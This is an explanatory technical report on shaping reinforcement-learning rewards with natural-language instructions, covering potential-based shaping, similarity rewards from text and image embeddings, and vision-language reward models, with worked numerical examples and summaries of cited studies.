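# Adjusting reinforcement-learning rewards with natural-language instructions, compared with learned reward models

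## Reinforcement learning, rewards and the supervising agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Usually a programmer writes a formula for it in advance. A supervisor, who may be a person or another AI system, can instead write an instruction such as "climb down the ladder", and an intermediate program gives the agent reward when its behaviour fits the words. Much depends on this program, because it has to convert text and behaviour into a number. In a competing approach, now common in training language models, people compare examples of behaviour instead of writing instructions, and a model learns from their comparisons what reward to give.

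Both approaches exist because good reward formulas are hard to write. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) explains that designers only need to know how to rate solutions to a task, not how to solve it, so an agent can become better at the task than they are. But Roy also points out that the formula typically leaves out something its designers value, and that wide exploration will eventually lead the agent to a situation where the omission matters.

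### States, actions and returns

For example, an agent might start on the upper floor of a small two-floor building, with a ladder leading down and a key on the ground floor. The supervisor gives it the instruction "climb down the ladder, then get the key".

The *state* is the full description of the situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, where the key is and whether the agent holds it. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as a camera image or a line of text. *elsciRL* (Osborne, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), which presents a software library for adding language to reinforcement-learning problems, gives the example of a patient record in which a height of 190 cm and a weight of 70 kg become a phrase about a tall man of slim build. Many records produce the same phrase, so an agent that receives only the phrase cannot tell those patients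 apart. Similarly, in the building, the text "you are next to a ladder" might describe both the top of the ladder and its foot.

An *action* is one of the moves open to the agent, such as a step, a climb or a grab. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses, written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. After each action the environment moves to a new state and pays a reward r. Suppose the building pays 1 for picking up the key and 0 for everything else. The *return* adds up the rewards of a whole run, with later ones counting for less:

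G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a key picked up at step 20 adds 0.82 to the return and a key picked up at step 100 adds 0.37, so a faster route is worth more. Roy gives a rule of thumb that rewards count up to about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps here. The agent learns by changing its policy to make the expected return as high as it can. The states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards and discount factor together form a Markov decision process.

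### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

Although a reward for the key alone is easy to write down, the agent has trouble learning from it. It begins by acting more or less at random, and every action earns zero reward until it happens to find the key.

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) explains why random play rarely finds rewards in this Atari game. To reach the key in the first room, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. The chance of doing all five at random is the product of the five separate chances, and in practice random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. The paper also considers a simpler problem, a row of N squares where one move takes the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps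 to find the reward at the end, or about a million steps for 20 squares. The basic argument for giving rewards along the way is that an extra reward on the tenth square would replace this search with two of roughly a thousand steps each.

Even after an agent finds a reward, it must work out which actions earned it, and *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) points out that this takes more repetition when rewards are rarer. If the agent in the building wandered for 200 steps before it touched the key, it cannot tell from that one success that climbing the ladder helped and the wandering did not.

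Instructions can help with this, at least for the parts of a task they cover. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a standard algorithm still scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge after 72 hours of play and more than 200 million frames. When the experimenters gave extra reward for carrying out a series of written commands, the agent reached a mean score of 400 and regularly left the first room. That room offers 400 points in total, 100 for the key and 300 for the exit, so the agent's progress ended about where the commands did. Salimans and Chen reached 74,500 points without language by starting each training run from a moment in one recorded game, first near the end and then steadily earlier. Their method needs the recording and a simulator that can jump to any moment in it, which are much harder to supply than a sentence.

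### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To compare a sentence with a situation, a program needs both in the same form. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained model produces for a text or an image, and training gives similar meanings similar lists. For words, this idea rests on the linguist J. R. Firth's remark that a word is known by the company it keeps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "scorpion" and "spider", which should have similar embeddings because they appear near the same other words.

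*Gemini Embedding 2* (Loher, Twu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that places text, images, audio and video in a single space. It is trained with contrastive learning, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that handles the same four media. Such models can turn a camera image of the agent at the ladder and the words "climb down the ladder" into two lists of numbers of equal length. With a text-only model, another program must first describe the observation in words.

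The usual way to compare two such lists, u and v, is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The answer is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the instruction is embedded as (3, 4), an image of the agent on the ladder as (4, 3) and an image of the agent at a window as (4, −3), the ladder image scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the window image scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

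### Where an instruction can enter

A written instruction can serve as an extra input to the policy, replace the agent's action, or change the agent's reward.

*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions as input. Its robots work in simulated kitchens and run one of two policies that already take a written instruction alongside the camera images. The policies are good at single skills, with success rates of 79.2% and 86.2%, but stall on tasks that chain several skills together. From a stalled position, 97% of attempts make no further progress within 320 steps. *CoachSI* therefore adds a coach, a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text). The coach receives the camera views and picks the next step from a list specific to the task, but never outputs movements itself. For warming a croissant, the list includes putting the croissant in the pan and turning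 on the burner.

When a program with access to the simulator's internals named the correct step, stalled robots completed their next subgoal 4.6 times as often. The gain was 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%, so most stalled robots still did not complete the subgoal. The vision-language model achieved 91% of that gain using only images. The content of the instruction mattered, because paraphrasing the original task made almost no difference and naming a wrong step did worse than leaving the instruction unchanged.

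Tao and colleagues then kept the coached attempts that succeeded, relabelled them with the original task instruction and trained the robot further on them. Across 18 long tasks, success without the coach rose from 47.4% to 59.3% when the coach had worked from a text description of the scene, and to 56.8% when it had worked from images. Using the coach during testing, with no extra training, lowered success to 41.9% because it also redirected attempts that the robot would have finished by itself. Tao and colleagues did not train a reward model.

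In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (Siedler and Gemp, 2025), instructions replace the actions of agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). The agents are three simulated aeroplanes learning to fight a wildfire. At intervals, a controller sends an instruction to a language model, which gives planes a destination. For up to 300 steps, automatic steering commands then overwrite the actions chosen by the planes' own policy. One controller fills in a fixed template that sends planes to their nearest fire. The other provides a free-form strategy like one a human might write, although a language model writes it in the experiment.

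Mean reward per episode was 238 with no controller. It rose to 438 or 376 with the template and 372 or 331 with the free-form strategy, depending on the language model used for translation. The template therefore did better in the results table, although the paper's abstract says the free-form controller had the stronger effect. The gap was proportionally wider on the reward for extinguishing trees (about 14 and 16 for the template, 6 and 7 for free-form text). The experiment is decent evidence that intervening works better than not intervening, but it provides no evidence that richer language works better than a simple standing order.

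Siedler and Gemp also changed the planes' rewards. They manually raised the maximum reward for extinguishing a tree from 5 to 1,000 and cut the reward for collecting water from 1 to 0.1. The rest of this report covers methods that would make such changes from a natural-language instruction, such as "concentrate on the burning trees".

A practical advantage of adjusting rewards with language is that the policy doesn't have to process language itself. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that their language-based rewards fit into any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent can also still work out for itself how to get down the ladder. But a changed reward takes effect only through further training, so it does nothing to a policy that has stopped learning. *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding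 and Discovery in Decision-Making* (2025) notes that work on language-based rewards mostly uses the language before training starts, so the trained agent cannot respond to new reports. Misreading an instruction also does more damage here, because an agent rewarded for the wrong thing will practise the mistake, while a coach that picks the wrong step can spoil an attempt.

### What the supervisor does

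Supervising includes writing the instruction, and may also include splitting it into steps, confirming that the system has interpreted it correctly, and judging the result. A person or a model can do any of these jobs. *MIRA* (2026) lists designing rewards and making decisions among the roles that language models now play in reinforcement learning.

*Select-to-Act* (2026) includes splitting in its formal definitions by adding a set of instructions I = {I₁, I₂, …} to the Markov decision process, each one a sentence of short-term guidance. In the building example, I₁ would be "climb down the ladder" and I₂ "get the key". Such instructions seldom form a complete procedure, and these two leave out how to find the ladder.

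The elsciRL library combines these jobs in one system. A user types an instruction, and a language model breaks it into steps. For each step, a program searches the descriptions of all stored states for the one with the highest cosine similarity. A second language model then checks whether that state completes the step. If it doesn't, the program lowers the match's score, the first model rewrites the step, and the search runs again. The user makes the final decision on each match. The agent earns an extra reward for reaching the confirmed states during training, but not during testing.

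| Job | Osborne and colleagues | Tao and colleagues | Siedler and Gemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the instruction | User | Task description from the benchmark | Fixed template, or a language model playing a human |
| Splitting it into steps | Language model | List for each task, from which the coach picks | Language model |
| Confirming the interpretation | Second language model, then the user | No one | No one |
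| Judging the result | Task reward | Simulator's success check | Task reward |

Confirmation by a supervisor is a limited safeguard. In one of the elsciRL mazes, two different steps matched the same square. Osborne and colleagues accept all their matches as valid, which they could judge because the environments are so simple. In another maze, both matched squares lay on the way to the goal, but a basic learning agent's test score fell from 1.00 without instructions to −0.10 with them because it got stuck at the intermediate target. A supervisor can therefore approve a correct interpretation and get a worse agent, depending on how the extra reward is combined with the task reward. Potential-based shaping is designed to prevent this by adding reward in a way that leaves the best policies unchanged.

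Any supervisor's judgment has to be turned into a number. Similarity matching does this by comparing embeddings and needs no labelled examples from the task. elsciRL, for example, uses cosine similarity to choose which states earn extra reward. Supervised grounding first trains a model on labelled pairs of behaviour and instruction. Goyal and colleagues' system uses such a model to turn a free-form instruction and the agent's actions into intermediate rewards. Preference comparison trains a reward model without instructions. A person or a model picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher.

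## How an instruction is added to a reward

Once a program has scored the agent's behaviour against an instruction, a designer can add the score to the task reward or use it as the whole reward. In the two-floor building, picking up the key earns a reward of 1, so the task reward already defines success. "Climb down the ladder" is only advice on how to reach the key, and the extra reward for following it is called a shaping reward. If picking up the key earned no reward, the instruction would have to define success, which is called specification. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the same distinction between adding to a task reward and replacing it.

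Suppose the program mistakes a window for the ladder. If its score is the whole reward, an agent that learns perfectly will end up at the window, and its rewards will give no sign of the mistake. If the score is only added to the game's reward, the agent still gets 1 for reaching the key, so it has a reason to leave the window and may lose only time. This holds only if the extra reward cannot outweigh the reward for the key. Bahrpeyma recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly.

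### A bonus that makes looping pay

The same thing can happen with three states: the start A, the ladder B and the goal C, where the key is. The agent can move back and forth between A and B, or go from B to C, which ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9, and the task reward is 1 on entering C. Going from A to B to C earns the reward on the second step, so the discounted return is 0.9. Going back and forth between A and B has a return of 0.

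Now add a bonus of 0.5 for every entry to B, as a naive reward for "go to the ladder":

Walk to C: 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

Loop forever: 0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9⁴ × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

The best policy now never picks up the key. A smaller bonus would fix this, but how small it must be depends on the discount factor and on how quickly the agent can repeat the loop. Here any bonus below about 0.21 works. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit drops to about 0.02 because later bonuses count for more.

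### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is a rough rating of how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the shaping reward

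F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it reaches a promising state and loses reward when it leaves. Let Φ(B) = 0.5 and let Φ be 0 elsewhere. Entering B now adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 0.5 whichever way the agent goes. The discounted reward for one trip round the loop is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. For the walk to C, it is 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

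| Reward | Loop between A and B | Walk to C |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Task reward plus bonus | 2.63 | 1.4 |
| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bonus only | 2.63 | 0.5 |
| Potential-based shaping only | 0 | 0 |

The theorem of Ng and colleagues is that this works for every choice of Φ: the policies that are best with the shaping reward are the same ones that are best without it. To prove it, take any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

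(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives γΦ(s₁) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. After T steps, what remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, γᵀ approaches zero, and so does the first term if the potentials are bounded. The shaping rewards therefore add −Φ(s₀) to the return, whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from a given start state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

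If a run ends after a finite number of steps, the first term does not vanish by itself, so the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Suppose a trapdoor at A ends the run and a faulty program gives the trapdoor a potential of 2. The agent then receives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for falling through, twice the value of the key, and no later step subtracts this reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the same rule applies to the state in which a time limit ends a run.

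The theorem also has a converse. If a shaping reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and is not potential-based, it makes a wrong policy the best one in some environment. A bonus of 0.2 for entering B doesn't change the best policy in the three-state building, but the designer can't tell that without knowing the building.

The last row of the table shows why specification cannot have the same guarantee. With no task reward, potential-based shaping makes every policy equally good, so it cannot define a task. A reward that defines a task must favour some policies over others, and an error in that reward can favour the wrong ones.

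For the same reason, a supervisor cannot use potential-based shaping to overrule the task reward. Suppose a chute leads straight from A to C, and taking it is worth 1, while the ladder route is worth 0.9. The chute is dangerous, so the supervisor writes "use the ladder". A potential based on this instruction may lead the agent to try the ladder sooner, but taking the chute remains the best policy unless the supervisor changes the task.

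### Paying once per instruction

A simpler way to stop the looping is to give the bonus for each instruction only once per run. The loop in the three-state building is then worth 0.5, below the 1.4 for reaching the key. But a one-time bonus can still change the best policy. In the building with the chute, the ladder route is worth 1.4 with its bonus and the chute is worth 1, so the agent learns the slower ladder route even if the supervisor meant the ladder only as a hint.

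*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) combines the one-time bonus with two further rules. Its agents work in small grid worlds on tasks such as putting a red ball next to a green key. An agent earns a bonus λ the first time in a run that it completes a simpler instruction, such as "go to the red ball", that a trained model classifies as relevant.

When the agent completes the whole task, the program subtracts the bonuses from the final reward, enlarging each one to make up for discounting. On the ladder route it would subtract 0.5/0.9 from the final reward of 1. The route is then worth 0.9 again, and the chute is the better choice. When the agent fails, it keeps its bonuses. Subtracting them after a failure would also leave the best policy unchanged, but an unsuccessful run would then have a return of zero, and the bonuses might no longer guide exploration.

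Since failed runs keep their bonuses, the bonuses have to be small enough that failing never pays better than succeeding:

λ < γᴴ r_H / |G|

Here H is the maximum number of steps, r_H is the reward for succeeding on the last of them, and |G| is the number of simple instructions. In one of the tasks, H is 128, |G| is 36, γ is 0.99 and r_H is 2. The limit is then about 0.015, which is tiny compared with the reward the bonus is meant to lead to. Mirchandani and colleagues allow larger bonuses when the designer knows more about the task, such as how many steps a good solution takes, and found that these can speed up learning.

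The proof covers only states from which the agent can still finish in time. It also assumes that the number of steps a policy needs is fixed. If success depends partly on luck, an agent might learn a policy that succeeds slightly less often but collects more bonuses in the runs that fail.

### Instructions that depend on the past, or that change

Some instructions cannot be checked from the current state alone. An agent standing beside the key may or may not have used the ladder, so its position doesn't show whether it has followed "climb down the ladder, then get the key". *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the potential on the history h of visited states instead:

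F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

where h′ is the history one step later. The terms cancel as before. The potential that Goyal and colleagues use, which rates the mix of actions taken so far, also depends on the past.

The agent needs access to the relevant part of the history. Otherwise, the same move from the same state would earn different rewards at different times, and the agent could not tell why. For a list of instructions, a marker showing which ones the agent has completed is enough. Bahrpeyma treats such a marker as part of the state, so the original theorem applies.

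Instructions about actions, such as "jump", cause a different problem. An agent often chooses an action by comparing *Q-values*, which estimate the return from taking each action in the current state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that an ordinary potential lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves their ranking unchanged. A potential that also depends on the action lowers them by different amounts, so the agent has to add the potential back before comparing them.

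Designers can easily change the best policy by accident when they add a shaping reward. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting a very wide class of rewards into potentials that depend on state, action and time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change the best policy, and they proposed shrinking the shaping reward to zero by the end of training instead.

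A supervisor may also rewrite an instruction while the agent is still learning, which changes the potential from Φₖ to Φₖ₊₁. As Bahrpeyma sets out, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the program uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Suppose the supervisor withdraws the ladder instruction while the agent is standing at B. The agent has already earned 0.45 for arriving. Under this formula it still loses 0.5 when it leaves, and the two cancel after discounting. If the program instead applied the new potential, now zero everywhere, to both ends of the move, the agent would leave with the 0.45 intact. A supervisor who kept issuing the instruction and withdrawing it while the agent was at B could then let the agent gain reward by looping again.

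### No promise about learning speed

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how soon an agent will find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that instead starts with each Q-value raised by Φ(s). The two learn in the same way if they store their Q-values in a table and the potential is fixed. The instruction therefore works like a first guess that experience can correct, though correcting a bad one takes time.

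Even a perfectly accurate potential can fail to help. In their 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, setting each square's potential to the best return achievable from it. The best moves then earned a shaped reward of zero and all others earned less. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but with starting values of 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. When the values start at 1, every action at first earns less than its estimate, so the agent keeps trying all of them. When they start at −1, even a bad action gets a higher value than the untried ones, so the agent repeats it.

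Adding a suitable constant to the potential can correct this mismatch, except in final states, where the potential has to stay at zero. On a version of the grid that subtracted 1 from the reward at each step, the constant was large enough that this exception made ending a run anywhere look attractive, and some agents kept returning to a square where time had once run out.

Discounting can also penalize slow progress. With γ = 0.9, an agent that moves from a potential of 0.5 to one of 0.54 receives 0.9 × 0.54 − 0.5 = −0.014, although it has moved closer to the goal. The problem shrinks as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, only increases below about 0.005 from that starting point earn a negative reward. Goyal and colleagues built a potential from instructions, and it significantly slowed learning on one of their 15 tasks. Credit for partial matches can also slow an agent down.

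### A potential built by a vision-language model

Because a wrong potential leaves the best policy unchanged, a model that takes little compute and is unreliable might be good enough to supply one. Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, using simulated robot arms that press buttons and open doors, windows and microwaves. The task reward is 1 for each step in which the object is in its goal position and 0 otherwise. A person writes a short goal, such as "Open the microwave door", and the system builds the potential from that text and camera images.

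The robot first explores without guidance for 10,000 steps while the system stores images. From then on, every 4,000 steps, the system picks 20 random pairs of images and asks a vision-language model which image in each pair better achieves the goal. A second, smaller network learns to give each image a score r, so that the model's preferred images tend to score higher. The network treats the probability that image i beats image j as

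exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

The potential is then Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so reaching the goal still earns a positive reward. Terminal states get a potential of 0. The vision-language models have 16 billion and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card.

On five tasks, the robots learned faster with this potential than with the task reward alone. In the button-pressing task, they also learned faster than with a hand-designed reward that used the exact positions of the gripper and the object. Learning was slower and less reliable in the simulated kitchen, which has more objects and an arm with more joints.

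For comparison, Müller and Kudenko trained a similar scoring network and added its output directly to the task reward. This helped about as much as the potential on two of the five tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, but interfered with learning a good policy on the other three. All five tasks had a correct task reward, so the failures support the point that an extra reward is safe only in the right form.

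The vision-language models were often wrong. They chose the correct image in 75% of comparisons for the microwave, 70% for a stove burner and 55% for the window. For opening a drawer and opening a door, they scored about 48%, slightly worse than always choosing the first image. Using the scores directly interfered with the burner task, where accuracy was 70%, but not with the window task, where it was 55%, so average accuracy did not predict whether direct use was safe. On the drawer and door tasks, the potential still slightly improved on the task reward alone, although its labels were no better than guesses.

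Another experiment makes it hard to attribute that slight improvement to the instruction. Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with labels computed from the simulator and flipped a fixed share of them, with 20 training runs at each accuracy level. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with gains at 60% accuracy and above. When every label was wrong, the robots did worse than unguided ones early in training, but they still learned the task and eventually outperformed the unguided robots. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may make robots explore more. If so, some of the advantage over the task reward alone doesn't come from the instruction's content, and a potential with random labels would be a fairer comparison.

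Researchers also dispute whether the theorem covers this system. Robots trained this way learn repeatedly from stored experience, and the system recomputes the stored shaping rewards each time the potential changes. Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 proof for changing potentials, but Bahrpeyma objects that the proof requires the potentials in force when the robot made each move. If the system updates only the potential of the state entered, the terms no longer cancel. If it updates the potentials of both the state left and the state entered, which is the more natural reading of the published algorithm, each version of the potential leaves the best policy unchanged. However, the robot is then learning from a series of different rewards, which the 2012 proof does not cover. On the tasks tested, good policies usually survived the changes.

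## Matching observations to instructions by similarity

Similarity matching computes a reward from how close an observation's embedding is to the instruction's. In a small environment, the program can search all the states for the one closest to the instruction and give a bonus there. When there are too many states to list, as with camera images, it can score each observation by its similarity to the instruction and use the score as the reward.

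### Self-completing instructions in elsciRL

The elsciRL library searches for the state that completes each instruction. Osborne and colleagues call these instructions self-completing because the program, not a person, identifies that state.

Before training, the program collects the states it will search, either by exploring at random or from a full list that the designer supplies. It can't match an instruction to a state missing from this collection. The designer therefore has to know roughly which situations can occur, although not which of them are good. Osborne and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, where the combinations of available items define every possible state.

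An *adapter* then describes each state in words. It can follow fixed rules that, for example, produce "A wall is on your left" for a square in a maze, or it can be a language model that receives the state, the previous actions and the legal moves. The program keeps the model's first description of each state and stores it with the state's coordinates.

Next, a language model splits the user's request into steps. In one experiment, set in a classroom drawn as a grid, the user wanted a paper to reach the teacher without going to a disruptive student. The language model, Llama 3.2, wrote two steps: move away from the student, then hand the paper to the teacher while avoiding the student.

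MiniLM, a small text encoder, embeds each step and every stored description. For a step I, the program picks the state s that gives the highest value of

cos(e(I), e(f(s)))

where f(s) is the adapter's description of the state and e gives the embedding of a text. Some state always has the highest value, so the search returns an answer even if no state satisfies the step. Two checks guard against this. A second language model judges whether the chosen state completes the step. If it rejects the match, the program lowers that match's score, the first model rewrites the step, and the search runs again, up to a limit. The user then confirms or rejects the result.

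Each confirmed state becomes an intermediate goal, stored as coordinates, so an agent that receives only numbers can learn from the instruction. The agent practises the steps in order for a limited number of runs and earns the extra reward only during those runs.

In the classroom, the matched squares lead around the student to the teacher. One match in a U-shaped maze looks more like luck. The user asked for two exact positions, but the language model wrote general advice. Its second piece of advice was about backing out of dead ends and didn't mention the maze's goal, yet it matched the square that holds the goal.

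Osborne and colleagues trained two kinds of agent. A Q-learning agent uses a lookup table with separate values for every state. A deep Q-network estimates the values with a neural network, so it can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. The results table gives test scores without instructions and then with them.

| Task | Description of states | Q-learning | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
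| Classroom | Numbers | −0.48 → −0.33 | −0.49 → −0.28 |
| Classroom | Rule-based text | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.05 → 0.16 |
| Classroom | Language model's text | −0.78 → −0.77 | −0.69 → −0.64 |
| Frozen lake | Numbers | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Frozen lake | Rule-based text | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Frozen lake | Language model's text | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.10 |
| U-shaped maze | Standard | 1.00 → −0.10 | −0.10 → −0.10 |
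| U-shaped maze | Language model's text | 0.96 → 0.96 | −0.10 → 0.12 |
| Double-T maze | Standard | 0.99 → −0.10 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Double-T maze | Language model's text | 0.22 → 0.23 | −0.10 → 0.99 |

Scores rose in 11 of the 20 comparisons, stayed the same in six and fell in three. Four of the gains were only 0.01. Two of the falls were very large, and both were for agents that already solved their maze almost perfectly, so instructions could barely have improved their scores.

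The agent's score fell from 1.00 to −0.10 when it got stuck at the intermediate goal, and a wrong match cannot explain this fall. The Q-learning agent that received the language model's descriptions had the same two target squares in the same maze, and its score stayed at 0.96. In the double-T maze, one deep Q-network failed without instructions and scored 0.99 with them.

These swings are hard to interpret because each score comes from the best of ten trained agents. Osborne and colleagues caution that ten training runs may be too few, and that in some cases perhaps no agent explored well enough to learn. They call for more instructions and applications before anyone draws firm conclusions. The library is still in development, with a new version from December 2025 listed on PyPI (2025), the public index of Python software.

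### Word counts and better encoders

The library's users can choose the encoder. The simplest one counts how often each word occurs, and two small examples show how badly it can fail.

Take the instructions "put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup". With the words in the order put, the, cup, on, plate, both have the counts (1, 2, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding gives 8, and each list has length √8, so

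cos = 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1

An agent that put the plate on the cup would earn the full reward for the opposite instruction.

Now take "do not step on the ice" and "step on the ice". With the words in the order do, not, step, on, the, ice, the counts are (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), so

cos = 4 / (√6 × √4) ≈ 0.82

The paraphrase "keep off the frozen lake" shares only the word "the" with "do not step on the ice", so their cosine similarity is 1/(√5 × √6), or about 0.18. An instruction is therefore much closer to its opposite than to a paraphrase when similarity is measured by word counts.

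A trained encoder can handle the paraphrase, because training gives "ice" and "frozen lake" similar embeddings. An encoder that takes word order into account can also give the two cup sentences different embeddings. For the reward to be useful, though, the correct arrangement has to score higher than the wrong one by more than the score varies for irrelevant reasons, such as lighting or a longer description.

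Prohibitions cause a further problem that a better encoder alone cannot solve. The states that satisfy "do not step on the ice" include every square of dry land, and they may have nothing else in common. Searching for the single closest state would turn the prohibition into an instruction to go to one safe square. In the classroom experiment, the request to avoid the student likewise became extra reward for visiting two squares. Any penalty for giving the paper to the student came from the task reward.

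### Rewarding camera images

For images, the usual encoder has been CLIP, a 2021 model trained on pictures and their captions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning over several time scales, gives the general form of the reward. If both embeddings have length 1, the cosine is simply their product:

r(s) = w(s) · u(g)

Here w(s) is the embedding of the image in state s and u(g) is the embedding of the instruction g.

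Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as the only reward. They call such a reward model a VLM-RM. In their main experiment, a simulated humanoid robot had to learn each pose from a single sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The program embeds the sentence once. As the robot moves, it stores images, embeds them in batches and gives the learning algorithm the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and the sentence's as the reward.

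*ReCAST* (2026), which concerns training image generators, notes that CLIP places images and texts in separate regions, so their cosine similarities fall in a narrow positive range. This doesn't hurt a search, which only needs the scores in the correct order. But a learning agent responds to the sizes of the scores, so it may get almost as much reward for a wrong pose as for the right one.

A reward that is nearly always positive also favours long runs. In CartPole, a standard test, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, and a run normally ends when the pole falls. Any constant positive reward would therefore teach the agent to balance, whatever the instruction. To prevent this, Rocamonde and colleagues made every run last 200 steps, so an agent could succeed only if the scores distinguished an upright pole from a fallen one.

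### Goal-baseline regularization

Details unrelated to the instruction, such as the robot's colour, the floor and the camera angle, also affect an image's embedding, and their effect can outweigh the difference between kneeling and standing. Rocamonde and colleagues address this with *goal-baseline regularization*, which uses a second sentence to describe the scene without the goal. For "a humanoid robot kneeling", this baseline is "a humanoid robot".

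Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, each scaled to length 1. The line L runs through b and g, so moving along it from b towards g represents the change from a robot in general to a kneeling robot. The reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to s, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine, because ‖s − g‖² equals 2 − 2(s · g) for lists of length 1. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line counts.

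For a small example, suppose embeddings have three entries and the third reflects only the background. Let

g = (0.8, 0.6, 0)

b = (1, 0, 0)

An image of a kneeling robot against an unusual background has the embedding (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), and an image of a standing robot against a plain background has (1, 0, 0).

| α | Kneeling, unusual background | Standing, plain background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
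| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Ordinary cosine similarity gives standing the higher reward. Regularization reverses the order because it reduces the influence of the background, but it can also remove useful information, since two short sentences may not capture everything that matters about the pose. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore treat α as a setting to tune, and they found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

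### What the humanoid robot learned

Rocamonde and colleagues first tried two simple control problems. In CartPole, the reward was highest when the pole stood upright, with or without regularization. In MountainCar, where a car must reach the top of a hill, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was a poor guide on the way there, and agents did not learn the task. After the experimenters drew the car and hill with realistic textures, agents succeeded in every run at most values of α.

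Textures mattered for the humanoid too. With the simulator's original appearance, the robot succeeded at kneeling in 36% of runs. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that a plain simulator looks too different from the captioned images CLIP learned from. Changing the textures does not change the task, so this kind of reward depends on how the world looks as well as on what the agent does.

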